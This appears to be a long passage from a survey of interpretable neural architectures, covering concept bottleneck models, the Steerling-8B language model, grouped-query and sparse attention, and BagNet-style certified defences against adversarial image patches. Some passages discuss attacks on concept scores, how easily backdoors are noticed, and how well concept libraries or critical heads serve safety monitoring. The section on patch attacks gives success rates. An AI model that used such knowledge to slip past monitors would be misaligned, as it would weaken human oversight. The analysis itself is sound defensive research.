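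The most detailed evidence comes from *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which looked for specialisation in neurons instead of whole experts. The study ranked neurons in six models by how much they contributed to the residual stream on text about mathematics, medicine, code and other subjects, taking account of the weight the router gave each expert. It then kept the top 6.25% for each subject. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples on different subjects shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

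The neurons for a subject are spread across many experts, and most experts contain neurons for several subjects. However, on average, 13–23% of experts held 66–83% of the neurons that were important for only one subject, and the router tended to send text on that subject to those experts. This explains how some researchers could find experts that favour a subject while others found no clear boundaries between experts.

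The sets depend on the format of the text as well as its subject. Zhou and colleagues found that the sets for multiple-choice questions and ordinary text on the same subject overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. Someone who used exam questions to find a model's medical neurons would therefore miss many of those active when it writes about medicine.

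## Routing predictions through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck, designers choose named concepts before training and make the network base its predictions on them. When designers instead limit a network's connections or activity, training still determines what each unit represents, and people have to work out names afterwards.

### From an image to concepts to a label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to convert an ordinary image classifier into one that predicts through named concepts. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept, then train each unit to match human labels for that concept. Everything after this layer receives only the concept scores. They tested the design on grading arthritis in knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joints, and on identifying 200 species of bird, using 112 concepts such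 as wing colour and beak shape.

Training combines two losses:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{label loss} + \lambda \times \text{concept loss}$$

The label loss measures errors in the final answer, the concept loss measures errors in the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept loss. In this joint version, training can adjust the concept scores if that improves the final answer. In a stricter, independent version, the part that turns concepts into an answer learns from the human concept labels, so it has no influence on the scores.

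The bottleneck did little harm to accuracy. On the x-rays, the joint model's typical error was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.441. On the birds, it got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network and 24.0% for the independent version.

In return, people can correct the model. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, they can change the bone spur score and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model that gave the concept loss too little weight, corrections made the grades slightly worse, because the scores didn't match their names closely enough.

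The bird results are optimistic because the researchers gave every bird of a species the same concept labels. A full set of corrected attributes therefore nearly identifies the species.

### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also tested whether the bottleneck makes a network more robust. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. During training, each species always appeared against one kind of scene. All the robins, for example, might be in front of the sky. For the test, they shuffled which species appeared against which scenes.

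| Model | Errors, original photographs | Errors, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

An ordinary network can learn to identify a robin by the sky behind it. That shortcut is less useful for predicting a single concept, such as black wings, because many species share the concept and each appears against a different scene. But the bottleneck model's errors still more than doubled, and its errors on the concepts themselves rose from about 3% to 7%.

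The bottleneck models also received 112 labels for each image that the ordinary network did not. Koh and colleagues trained another network that used these labels without routing its prediction through them, and it had the lowest error rate on the original photographs (16.2%). They did not report its error rate on changed backgrounds, so the test can't separate the effect of the bottleneck from that of the labels. They also warned against expecting robustness from an arbitrary set of concepts.

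### Leakage

A unit can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the score for "black wings" is 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for blackbirds. Both scores indicate black wings, but the rest of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes leakage to how these models are trained. Ordinary training makes each concept predictable from its unit but doesn't prevent the unit from encoding other information. The paper's "minimal" bottleneck also requires the unit to be predictable from the concept. In the example, knowing that the wings are black would then be enough to predict the score, so the score could carry little additional information about the species.

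Leakage may explain part of the joint model's advantage over the independent one. When Koh and colleagues passed on each concept's probability instead of its raw score, errors on the birds rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but corrections worked better. Koh and colleagues suspected that errors rose because probabilities made the network harder to train. Alternatively, squeezing the scores into a range from 0 to 1 may have left less room for extra information.

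### Attacks through the concepts

Labelled concepts should make some kinds of tampering harder. *Birds look like cars* (2025) argues that attacks that swap a classifier's learned prototypes would fail against a concept bottleneck, because its training ties each concept to a label. The labels would also make a planted backdoor easier to notice. But a short list of scores for named concepts gives an attacker clear targets.

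Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, measured how far the concept scores have to move before the predicted species changes. If the final stage is linear, the distance to a rival species is

$$\frac{\text{lead over the rival}}{\text{length of the difference between the two species' weights}}$$

If "hawk" leads "crane" by 1 and their weights differ by a vector of length 2, moving the concept scores by 0.5 is enough to erase the lead. In a bottleneck trained on 15 species, the average distance needed to erase the lead was 0.46. An extra training penalty increased it to 14.3, while accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.2%. A stronger penalty increased the distance to about 4,250 but reduced accuracy to 61.6%. Sridhar attributes an accuracy loss of only about 2% to the stronger penalty, but that was the loss under the weaker one.

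The larger distance can't be literal, because the model has 312 concepts with scores between 0 and 1, and no two sets of scores can be further apart than $\sqrt{312}$, about 17.7. Replacing one bird's scores with those of a bird the model assigns to another species would always change the answer, so a change of that size is always enough. The experiment has no ordinary network for comparison, so it can't show that the bottleneck made matters worse.

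*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary classifier with a concept bottleneck that has the same underlying network, testing both on artificial images. The researchers could alter an image smoothly, by shifting the list of numbers from which the generator makes it, or they could flip a concept such as wing colour.

Under random changes to bird images, the bottleneck changed its answer more often than the ordinary classifier at every strength. After correction for the number of tests, only the difference for five flipped concepts remained statistically significant. When an attack algorithm chose the changes, the bottleneck resisted smooth changes better than the ordinary classifier but concept changes worse. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed about robustness because they measured different things. One measured whether the concept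 scores stayed stable, and another measured whether the final answer stayed correct.

A model can be right to change its answer after a concept flip. If the generator turns a bird's black wings red, the bird may no longer look like the same species, and a model that relies on wing colour should respond to the change. The test still counts the original answer as correct. The researchers also attached their bottlenecks to networks that were already trained, so the results may not hold for networks trained with a bottleneck from the start.

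### A library of 33,000 concepts

Concept bottlenecks stayed small for years because people had to label the concepts. Guide Labs, an AI company, automated that work to train Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing 14 million distinct tags. The researchers grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had the model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, ranging from broad (machine learning) to narrow (gradient clipping). A smaller model then labelled a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens.

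To check that the names meant something to people, the researchers showed nine annotators the most typical words for each of 100 concepts, but not the concept's name. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and an incoherent one in 17%. In a second test, on 34 concepts, raters who did not know where each name came from rated the machine's names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for human names.

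The labels on the training text are less reliable than the names. A language model rated how well the labels fitted new passages, and the average score was 2.94 out of 5. The library also reflects what is common in the corpus. About 38% of its concepts belong to science, while only about eight labels concern alignment, so someone monitoring the model for misbehaviour would have few ready-made concepts to watch.

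### How Steerling-8B adds up a score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in randomly hidden tokens. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, using each finished block as context for the next. At each hidden position, it scores every possible token, as other language models do for the next token.

In an ordinary model, the vector $h$ that leaves the last layer goes straight to the matrix that computes these scores. In Steerling-8B, a concept module first splits it into three parts:

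$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The module computes the first part, $\hat{k}$, from the known concepts in the library. It multiplies each concept's learned direction by its activation, which is between 0 and 1, and adds up the results. It computes the second part, $\hat{u}$, the same way from about 100,000 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual channel, $\varepsilon$, holds whatever the first two parts leave out. It is separate from the residual stream.

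Multiplying each part by a token's weights gives that part's contribution to the token's score. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, $h = (2.3, 0.9)$, and the weights for the token "goal" are $(1, 0.5)$.

| Part | Activation × direction | Contribution to "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept: football | 0.9 × (2, 0) = (1.8, 0) | 1.80 |
| Known concept: cookery | 0.1 × (0, 2) = (0, 0.2) | 0.10 |
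| One unknown concept | 0.5 × (0.4, 1) = (0.2, 0.5) | 0.45 |
| Residual | What remains: (0.3, 0.2) | 0.40 |
| Total | (2.3, 0.9) | 2.75 |

The football concept accounts for most of the score. Setting its activation to zero and leaving the other parts alone would reduce the score from 2.75 to exactly 0.95. A sparse autoencoder only approximates a model's activations, so the calculated effect of a similar edit isn't guaranteed to be exact.

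However, the sum is exact whatever the concepts are. If the directions for football and cookery were random, the residual would change to make up the difference. Only training makes the concepts meaningful. One loss trains the model to detect a passage's labelled concepts, and another trains the unknown concepts to account for what the known ones miss. A third, the independence loss, penalises overlap between known and unknown concepts. Training also randomly drops parts of the residual so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

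Madsen and colleagues recognise that leakage can still occur. In their example, a concept called "sports" might also encode gender. The sum would correctly show how much the concept contributed, but the name would not fully describe what it encodes. To discourage this, they replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training, always at first and about half the time later. In the last stage of training on general text, they phased out the replacement so that the model would use its own predictions, as it does in use. None of their four interpretability measures tests for leakage directly.

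Concept contribution is the measure closest to the purpose of a bottleneck. It is the share of the total that comes from the known and unknown contributions rather than the residual, with each contribution counted by its absolute size. In the example it is 2.35 out of 2.75, or 0.85. For Steerling-8B it averages 0.876.

The 87.6% figure includes unknown concepts, so it is not the share of each prediction that named concepts explain. It can also mislead because it adds absolute sizes. If the known concepts add 10 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 10 and the residual adds 1, concept contribution is 20 out of 21, or 0.95, even though the residual decides the result. A separate figure for the known concepts would be more useful.

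The concept loss is also hard to interpret, because almost all concepts are absent from almost all passages, which makes a very low loss easy to reach. Steerling-8B scores 0.002, averaged over all 33,732 concepts. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage in the researchers' test. If that is typical, a model that gave every concept the same small probability, regardless of the text, would score about 0.0023.

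### Whether the penalty grows with scale

Madsen and colleagues claim that the concept module imposes a small, fixed offset on scaling instead of a penalty that grows. If so, its penalty would be far smaller than that of weight-sparse transformers or the ParityTransformer. They compared next-token predictors and diffusion models, each with and without the module, across three orders of magnitude of compute. For each of these four families, they found the best loss at four levels of compute and fitted a power law.

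| Family | Fall in loss per tenfold compute | Estimated loss floor |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 12.9% | 1.86 |
| Next-token with concepts | 14.9% | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 15.3% | 1.94 |

The percentages follow from the fitted exponents and look better than a fixed penalty, because the models with concepts improve faster and would eventually overtake the others if the trend continued. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that this would happen. They used the same concept library at every size, so the module made up 89% of the total in a network with 10 million parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models with concepts therefore did unusually badly, which made the later improvement look steeper.

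The estimated floors suggest the same problem. There is no obvious reason for a concept module to lower the floor by a quarter or more. The intervals around the estimates are also very wide, with a 90% interval of about 0.14 to 2.47 for the diffusion models with concepts.

The experiment is decent evidence against a large penalty that grows quickly. It is weaker evidence that the penalty is fixed, because the handicap on the smallest models shrinks as models grow and could hide a rising penalty. Repeating the comparison with a library that grows with the network would help to separate these two effects.

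Steerling-8B tests the prediction at a larger size. Its actual loss was 2.72. The researchers' preferred curve, fitted only to the small models, predicted 2.61, much closer than the 2.25 from a simple power law with no floor. The gap of 0.11 means that the model's geometric mean probability for the correct token was about 10% lower than predicted. The large model trained on a broader mixture of text than the small ones, which could account for some of the gap.

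But this only shows that a model with concepts roughly follows the curve for other such models. Measuring the penalty directly at this size would require an 8B diffusion model trained on the same data without the module, and the main results don't include one.

Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times more compute. Across seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% and the other models averaged 57.8%, a relative gap of about 10%. Steerling-8B beat Llama 2 (48.2%) and an early DeepSeek model (49.3%) but trailed OLMo 2 (67.3%). LLaDA, a diffusion model like Steerling-8B, scored 61.8%.

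The gap widened after all the models were trained to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6%, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of the five models in that comparison. LLaDA averaged 54.7%. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the concept module. Less compute may explain the whole gap, or the module may cause some of it.

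### Whether interpretability improves with scale

Madsen and colleagues report that all four of their interpretability measures improved with compute in the small models. They then made two predictions for Steerling-8B, one from compute alone and one from the number of parameters and training tokens. The table omits the concept loss.

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
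|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept alignment, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Concept alignment is a language model's rating of how well a concept's name matches the tokens its direction favours most. It was a little lower than both predictions. Concepts also contributed less than in the first prediction, leaving 12.4% to the residual instead of 8.5%.

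Whether Steerling-8B did better than predicted on independence loss depends on the choice of curve. The researchers emphasise that it did better than the first prediction, but its loss was two and a half times the second. The second curve also fitted the small models much better, explaining 94% of the variation between them instead of 75%. After instruction training the loss rose to 2.863, worse than either prediction, meaning that the known and unknown concepts overlapped more. Concept contribution and alignment improved slightly during the same stage.

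### What failed in pretraining and what the repairs did

Several problems appeared only in the full training run, which is a reason for caution about predictions from small models. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, peaked around the midpoint of training and then fell by about a quarter. Madsen and colleagues blame a schedule that gradually hid more of the text, up to about 80% of the tokens. That schedule had looked slightly better than the alternative in a model with 1 billion parameters. The independence loss also rose sharply in the last third of training, which had not happened in the small models.

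The model was also hard to control through its concepts. The researchers tried to steer it towards 72 concepts by adding each concept's direction to the activations in its later layers. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength they tried. A language model gave the resulting text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
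|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concepts more strongly than simply naming and describing them in the prompt, but the text was much worse.

Mid-training, a further run on 150 billion tokens, was meant to repair these faults. The researchers went back to hiding a random share of the text, added mathematics and code, and constrained the residual more strongly. They also limited each prediction to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts, so that a person would have at most 160 to examine. In four short phases, they trained the model to respond to added concept directions.

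The model's MMLU score rose from 29.8% to 46.4%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 14.0% to 44.4%. The independence loss fell by 19%. Steering improved too, but its combined score was still slightly below prompting's score before mid-training. Madsen and colleagues do not report whether the concepts that had never responded began to do so.

They had attributed the steering failures to a lack of practice, but a shorter experiment suggests that this was only part of the cause. Ordinary mid-training without steering practice raised the concept score from 1.072 to 1.208, and practice added only another 0.036. Practice mostly improved text quality, from 0.989 to 1.139.

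### What an open residual channel lets through

The residual channel would be unnecessary if the known and unknown concepts captured everything the model needed. Removing it would raise concept contribution to 1 by definition, because every prediction would then have to pass through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried removing it in a model with 1 billion parameters, but kept it because the model lost too much capability, even with more than 130,000 concepts available. Their evidence for a small loss of capability therefore applies only to the looser design, in which predictions can also use the residual channel.

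With the channel open, the module hardly restricts what the model can compute. The three parts always add up to the original vector, so when the model is in use, the matrix that scores tokens receives the same information as it would without the module. The restriction comes from training, which pushes the residual to stay small.

This makes corrections less dependable. Koh and colleagues noted in 2020 that people cannot cleanly change one concept if another path carries information about the same thing. In the earlier example, setting football to zero removes 1.8 from the score for "goal", but the unknown concept and the residual might also be responding to football and, if so, would keep raising the score.

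An average concept contribution of 0.876 could also hide rare misbehaviour, since it is compatible with a few predictions that depend almost entirely on the residual. Even a complete list of concepts would explain only the last step, because the module comes after all the transformer's layers. It can show that football raised a score, but not how the layers identified football as relevant. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

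Barbiero and colleagues' theory of interpretable models sets a stricter standard, under which fixing the concepts should fix the output. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should make no difference. Steerling-8B does not guarantee this, because its residual can change while its concepts stay the same. Barbiero and colleagues compared their language models with matched opaque controls, which Steerling-8B lacks, but their results may not hold at 8 billion parameters or with a concept library as broad as Steerling's. Training Steerling-8B twice more, once without the concept module and once without the residual channel, would show how much each version of the bottleneck affects performance at that size.

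## Limiting attention and context

Naming the concepts behind a prediction does not show which words or pixels led to them. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so limiting attention limits which parts of the input can affect a prediction. Designers can make attention heads share some of their parts, remove most of the connections, or shrink the span of input that each position can attend to.

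In an ordinary transformer, each attention head can connect every position in a text to itself and to all earlier positions. A text of $T$ tokens therefore has $T(T+1)/2$ possible connections per head, which is 2,080 for 64 tokens and about 8.2 billion for 128,000.

### Heads that share keys and values

In standard multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Grouped-query attention keeps the queries separate but makes each group of heads share one set of keys and values. Head $i$ then computes

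$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}, \qquad r = \frac{h}{n_{kv}}$$

where $h$ is the number of query heads in the layer, $n_{kv}$ the number of key-value sets, $d$ the width of a head, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value sets per layer, so $r$ is 7. Heads 0 to 6 use set 0, heads 7 to 13 use set 1, and so on. Seven heads in a group can look in seven different places, but any of them that look in the same place read the same value.

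Developers adopted this design to save memory. A model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and in this case sharing them makes the store seven times smaller.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) tested whether sharing keys and values also concentrates a behaviour in fewer heads. The study compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which share keys and values. For each behaviour, Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance until the model had lost 80% of its performance.

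The first task was to name the recipient in sentences such as "Priya and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". The second was to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, which is what induction circuits do. The third was to recall facts that all the models in a family could produce.

| Model | Naming the recipient | Repeated sequence | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
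| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

On these tasks, the number of ablations depended much more on the model's family than on its size. The contrast is largest for facts, where Pythia-1.4B needed 50 ablations and Qwen2.5-1.5B needed one. But the number also depends heavily on which facts are tested. Pythia-6.9B needed only four ablations, instead of 93, on the larger set of facts that it could itself recall. For the smallest Qwen model, the study reports eight ablations for facts in the text but one in the table.

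Sharing may not have caused the difference. The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and Venkatesh had no matched pair of models trained with and without sharing. The prompts for the factual task differed too, with questions and answers for Qwen and unfinished sentences for Pythia.

An ablation also removes more from a Qwen model, because taking out one key-value set disables the six or seven query heads that depend on it. The five most important heads for naming recipients in Qwen2.5-1.5B all share one set, so they amount to one finding. The six ablations that broke the repeated-sequence task in Qwen2.5-7B could have disabled as many as 42 query heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B. The gap on shared facts remains after this correction, since 6 query heads is still far fewer than 50.

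The location of the critical heads is a bigger problem. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important heads for naming recipients and for recalling facts are in the first layer and depend on the same key-value set. These tasks have little in common, so that set probably does something general that all the later layers need, such as joining fragments of words. Disabling these heads would then disrupt both tasks without explaining how the model performs either one.

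Venkatesh's control ablations removed heads in other layers and did no damage, which shows that removing an arbitrary head is not enough to break the behaviour. A better control would remove the critical first-layer heads and check whether the model could still predict ordinary text.

### One critical head

If sharing does concentrate a behaviour in one place, the behaviour becomes easier to find, because a single ablation is enough to reveal the head responsible. Earlier work on GPT-2 identified backup heads for naming recipients. When an important head has backups, ablating it may do little harm, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant.

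The same lack of backups makes the behaviour fragile. Removing one key-value set from Qwen2.5-1.5B cut its accuracy on facts by 97%. Other damage to that set, such as from storing the weights at lower precision or careless fine-tuning, might have a similar effect. Pythia's spread-out circuits are harder to explain but would probably lose performance more gradually.

Venkatesh argues that concentrated circuits would also suit safety monitoring, because the critical heads in Qwen were the same for easy and hard facts. In Pythia-1.4B, by contrast, the most important head moved from layer 12 to layer 23 when the facts changed. But a monitor needs a component whose activity differs between good and bad behaviour. A general-purpose head in the first layer would be stable but provide very little information about that difference.

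Most leading models already use grouped-query attention or something similar, so any gain in interpretability from it would require no further loss of performance. A matched experiment is therefore worth running, even though the current evidence is weak.

### Removing connections after pretraining

Grouped-query attention leaves every pair of positions connected. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead trained finished models further to use as few of these connections as possible.

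Ordinary attention can't switch a connection off completely, because softmax always gives every token at least a tiny share. The researchers therefore added a gate to each connection. The gate between positions $i$ and $j$ is open with probability

$$\sigma(q_i^{\top} k_j)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the query and key match with a score of 2, the gate is open 88% of the time, and at −4 it is open about 2% of the time. A closed gate passes on exactly nothing.

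The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of open connections, which training tries to minimise while keeping the loss below a target. The penalty on open gates automatically increases when the loss is under the target and decreases when it is over.

GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44%. For GPT-2, trained on 64-token texts, that is about 5 of the 2,080 possible pairs per head, so a typical head attends to nothing at most positions. A simpler rule that kept only the strongest connection at every position would have kept 64 pairs per head.

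Draye and colleagues say the method causes no loss in performance, which is nearly right. Their target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, whose original loss was 2.25. The 0.04 increase means OLMo's typical probability for the correct token fell by about 4%. Its benchmark scores stayed close to the original.

The circuits became smaller after the extra training. When GPT-2 had to copy a string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right answer, down from 61. Across all the tasks and both models, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

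The figure for heads is a fairer measure than the figure for connections. A model that has lost more than 99% of its connections will have fewer of them in its circuits even if the computation is no simpler, as with Zhang's pruned image classifiers. The researchers also tried two ways of switching off the rest of the model and reported whichever gave the smallest circuit. Drori's tests on weight-sparse models are a reason to check that such small circuits match what the full model does.

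A second analysis of GPT-2 traced how one feature influences another through attention. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the answer "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than 40 in the original. All five read from the word "large" and write directly to the final position. Tracing one prompt took minutes instead of hours because the program could skip every closed connection.

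This takes much less compute than training a weight-sparse transformer, and for OLMo the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights. But the method leaves the MLPs dense, and the texts were only 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. A model that has to find one clause in a long contract may need more connections. Barez and colleagues list the need to fine-tune a trained language model as the method's main limitation, and Draye and colleagues leave open whether applying a penalty from the start of training would produce simpler circuits.

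### Classifying images from small patches

The effects of limiting context are easiest to measure in vision. A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. A unit in a convolutional layer typically takes input from a square of 3 × 3 units in the layer below, so a unit in the second such layer depends on 5 × 5 pixels, and the receptive field keeps growing with depth. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, it reaches 483 × 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the usual 224-pixel image.

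Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, stopped this growth by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 convolutions with 1 × 1 convolutions, which cover a single position. In these networks, called BagNets, each final feature depends only on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores every patch for every class and averages the scores, regardless of where the patches are in the image.

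Because the final score is a plain average, a BagNet provides an exact map of how much each patch contributed. These maps showed that the network sometimes relied on unexpected cues. It recognised the tench, a fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, since anglers hold their catch up for the camera. It mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because the picture also contained pieces of green cucumber. The maps show where the evidence is but not how the network scored each patch, because each patch still passes through many layers.

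A BagNet's output also doesn't depend on whether the parts of an object fit together. Five loose wheels would count as more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle. Even so, the correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels 87.6% of the time with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. The 17-pixel version matched AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012.

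*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) later retrained these networks with better methods and limited vision transformers in a similar way. Its transformer divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of tokens, each 16 pixels wide, and the restricted versions allow attention only within small groups of tokens. Accuracy here is the share of images for which the top guess is correct.

| Network | What each feature can see | Accuracy | Images per second |
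|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 80.1% | 296 |
| BagNet-45 | 45 × 45 pixels | 74.7% | 185 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 73.0% | 192 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 67.3% | 192 |
| Vision transformer | Whole image | 83.7% | 192 |
| Groups of 14 × 2 tokens | 224 × 32 pixels | 79.4% | 195 |
| Groups of 14 × 1 tokens | 224 × 16 pixels | 77.4% | 190 |
| Groups of 2 × 2 tokens | 32 × 32 pixels | 72.7% | 167 |

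BagNets become steadily less accurate as their view of the image narrows. Narrowing the view does not make them faster, because they shrink the image less between layers and so have more positions to process.

Some of the loss in accuracy came from poor training. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) reported 56.5% accuracy for BagNet-17 and 76.1% for ResNet-50, a gap of almost 20 points. Three years later the gap was 13 points. More training is unlikely to close it completely, because some objects are hard to recognise from patches 17 pixels wide.

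### Why a small view allows a proof

Restricting each feature to a small part of the image makes it possible to prove that certain attacks will fail. In a patch attack, someone alters one small region of an image as much as they like, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign. Patches covering 3% of the pixels made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of the ImageNet pictures that Xiang and colleagues tested. A patch anywhere in the image can affect every feature in that network, because each feature can depend on the whole image.

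Suppose instead that each feature sees $r$ pixels along one side and that neighbouring features start $s$ pixels apart. A feature whose view starts at pixel $a$ covers pixels $a$ to $a + r - 1$. A patch of width $p$ starting at pixel $b$ covers $b$ to $b + p - 1$. The two overlap only if

$$b - r + 1 \le a \le b + p - 1$$

This range contains $p + r - 1$ whole numbers. Since views start only at every $s$-th pixel, the patch can touch at most

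$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features along each side.

BagNet-17 has views 17 pixels wide ($r = 17$), spaced 8 pixels apart ($s = 8$). A patch 32 pixels wide, or about 2% of the image, can affect at most 48/8 = 6 features per side, or 36 in total. The network has 26 × 26 = 676 features, so the patch leaves at least 94.7% of them unchanged. With 33-pixel views, it could affect up to 8 per side, or 64 in total.

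The bound alone isn't enough, because a patch can still dominate the average by giving its 36 features enormous scores. For each class, PatchGuard therefore finds the 6 × 6 block of features with the most evidence and deletes it before adding up the rest. It also sets negative scores to zero, so a patch can't subtract evidence.

This limits how much a patch can help a rival class. Suppose a rival has 60 points of evidence outside the patch. The defence deletes a block worth at least as many points as the patch adds, so the rival ends with at most 60. If the true class has 100 points outside the patch, the defence might delete its strongest remaining block, worth, say, 25 points, but the true class would still win with 75. If the same check succeeds for every rival and every patch position, no patch of that size can change the answer.

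PatchGuard certified 26.0% of ImageNet images in this way against a 2% patch, and classified 54.6% correctly without an attack. On an easier ten-class dataset, it certified the most images with 17-pixel views (86.7%), compared with 86.0% for 33-pixel views and 82.8% for 9-pixel views. With the 9-pixel views, the patch could affect fewer features, but the network made too many mistakes for this to help.

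### Certificates for networks that see everything

A network that takes in the whole image at once can also be certified against adversarial patches, but it has to run many times. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, covers parts of the image with blank masks, chosen so that at least one hides the patch wherever it is. To certify a test image, it checks that the classifier gives the right answer under every pair of masks.

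Suppose an attacker adds a patch to that image. When a mask hides the patch, the result is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier's answer is right and stays right under any second mask. If the answer under some other mask is wrong, it will change once a second mask hides the patch. The defence can therefore recognise the right answer as one that stays the same under every second mask. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) keeps this procedure and trains the classifier only on masked images. The guarantee still holds because the proof depends only on the classifier's answers under masks.

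Xiang and colleagues combined the two approaches in PatchCURE. A network with a small receptive field processes the image once, and the defence then masks the resulting features instead of the image, which avoids repeating most of the computation.

| Defence against a 2% patch | View | Accuracy without attack | Certified | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole image | 83.7% | 0% | 192 |
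| PatchGuard | 17 × 17 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177 |
| PatchCURE with BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115 |
| PatchCURE with a transformer | 224 × 32 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 190 |
| PatchCleanser | Whole image | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2 |

The most robust defence in this comparison has no architectural limit on its view, but it is about 90 times slower than the undefended network. Narrowing the view allows robustness to be certified with much less computation, which could be decisive for a car that has to read signs in real time but not for a hospital checking one scan.

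All these figures come from clean test images with known labels, but in use nobody knows whether an image already contains a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that PatchCURE can never certify an image on which a patch attack has succeeded, because its check requires the same answer under every pair of masks and hiding the patch changes the answer.

MRCert uses up to four masks at once and can certify some of these images. In the MRCert paper's tests against 32-pixel patches, PatchCURE certified 53.4% of clean images and MRCert certified 39.5%. Only 15.6% were certain to keep a certificate after an attacker added a patch, though this rose to 38.7% for 16-pixel patches. Both defences classified more than 81% of unaltered images correctly.

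*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, certifying 75.5% of images against a 2% patch with a full-view transformer and a single round of masks. The masks hide every possible patch $k$ times. If the predictions disagree, the defence picks the label with exactly $k$ votes, or the majority label if no label has exactly $k$. This figure should be treated with caution because the published theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that the vote must give the correct label. If an attacker left the true label with $k + 1$ votes, the defence might pick a majority label that the attacker controlled.

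### Long contexts in language models

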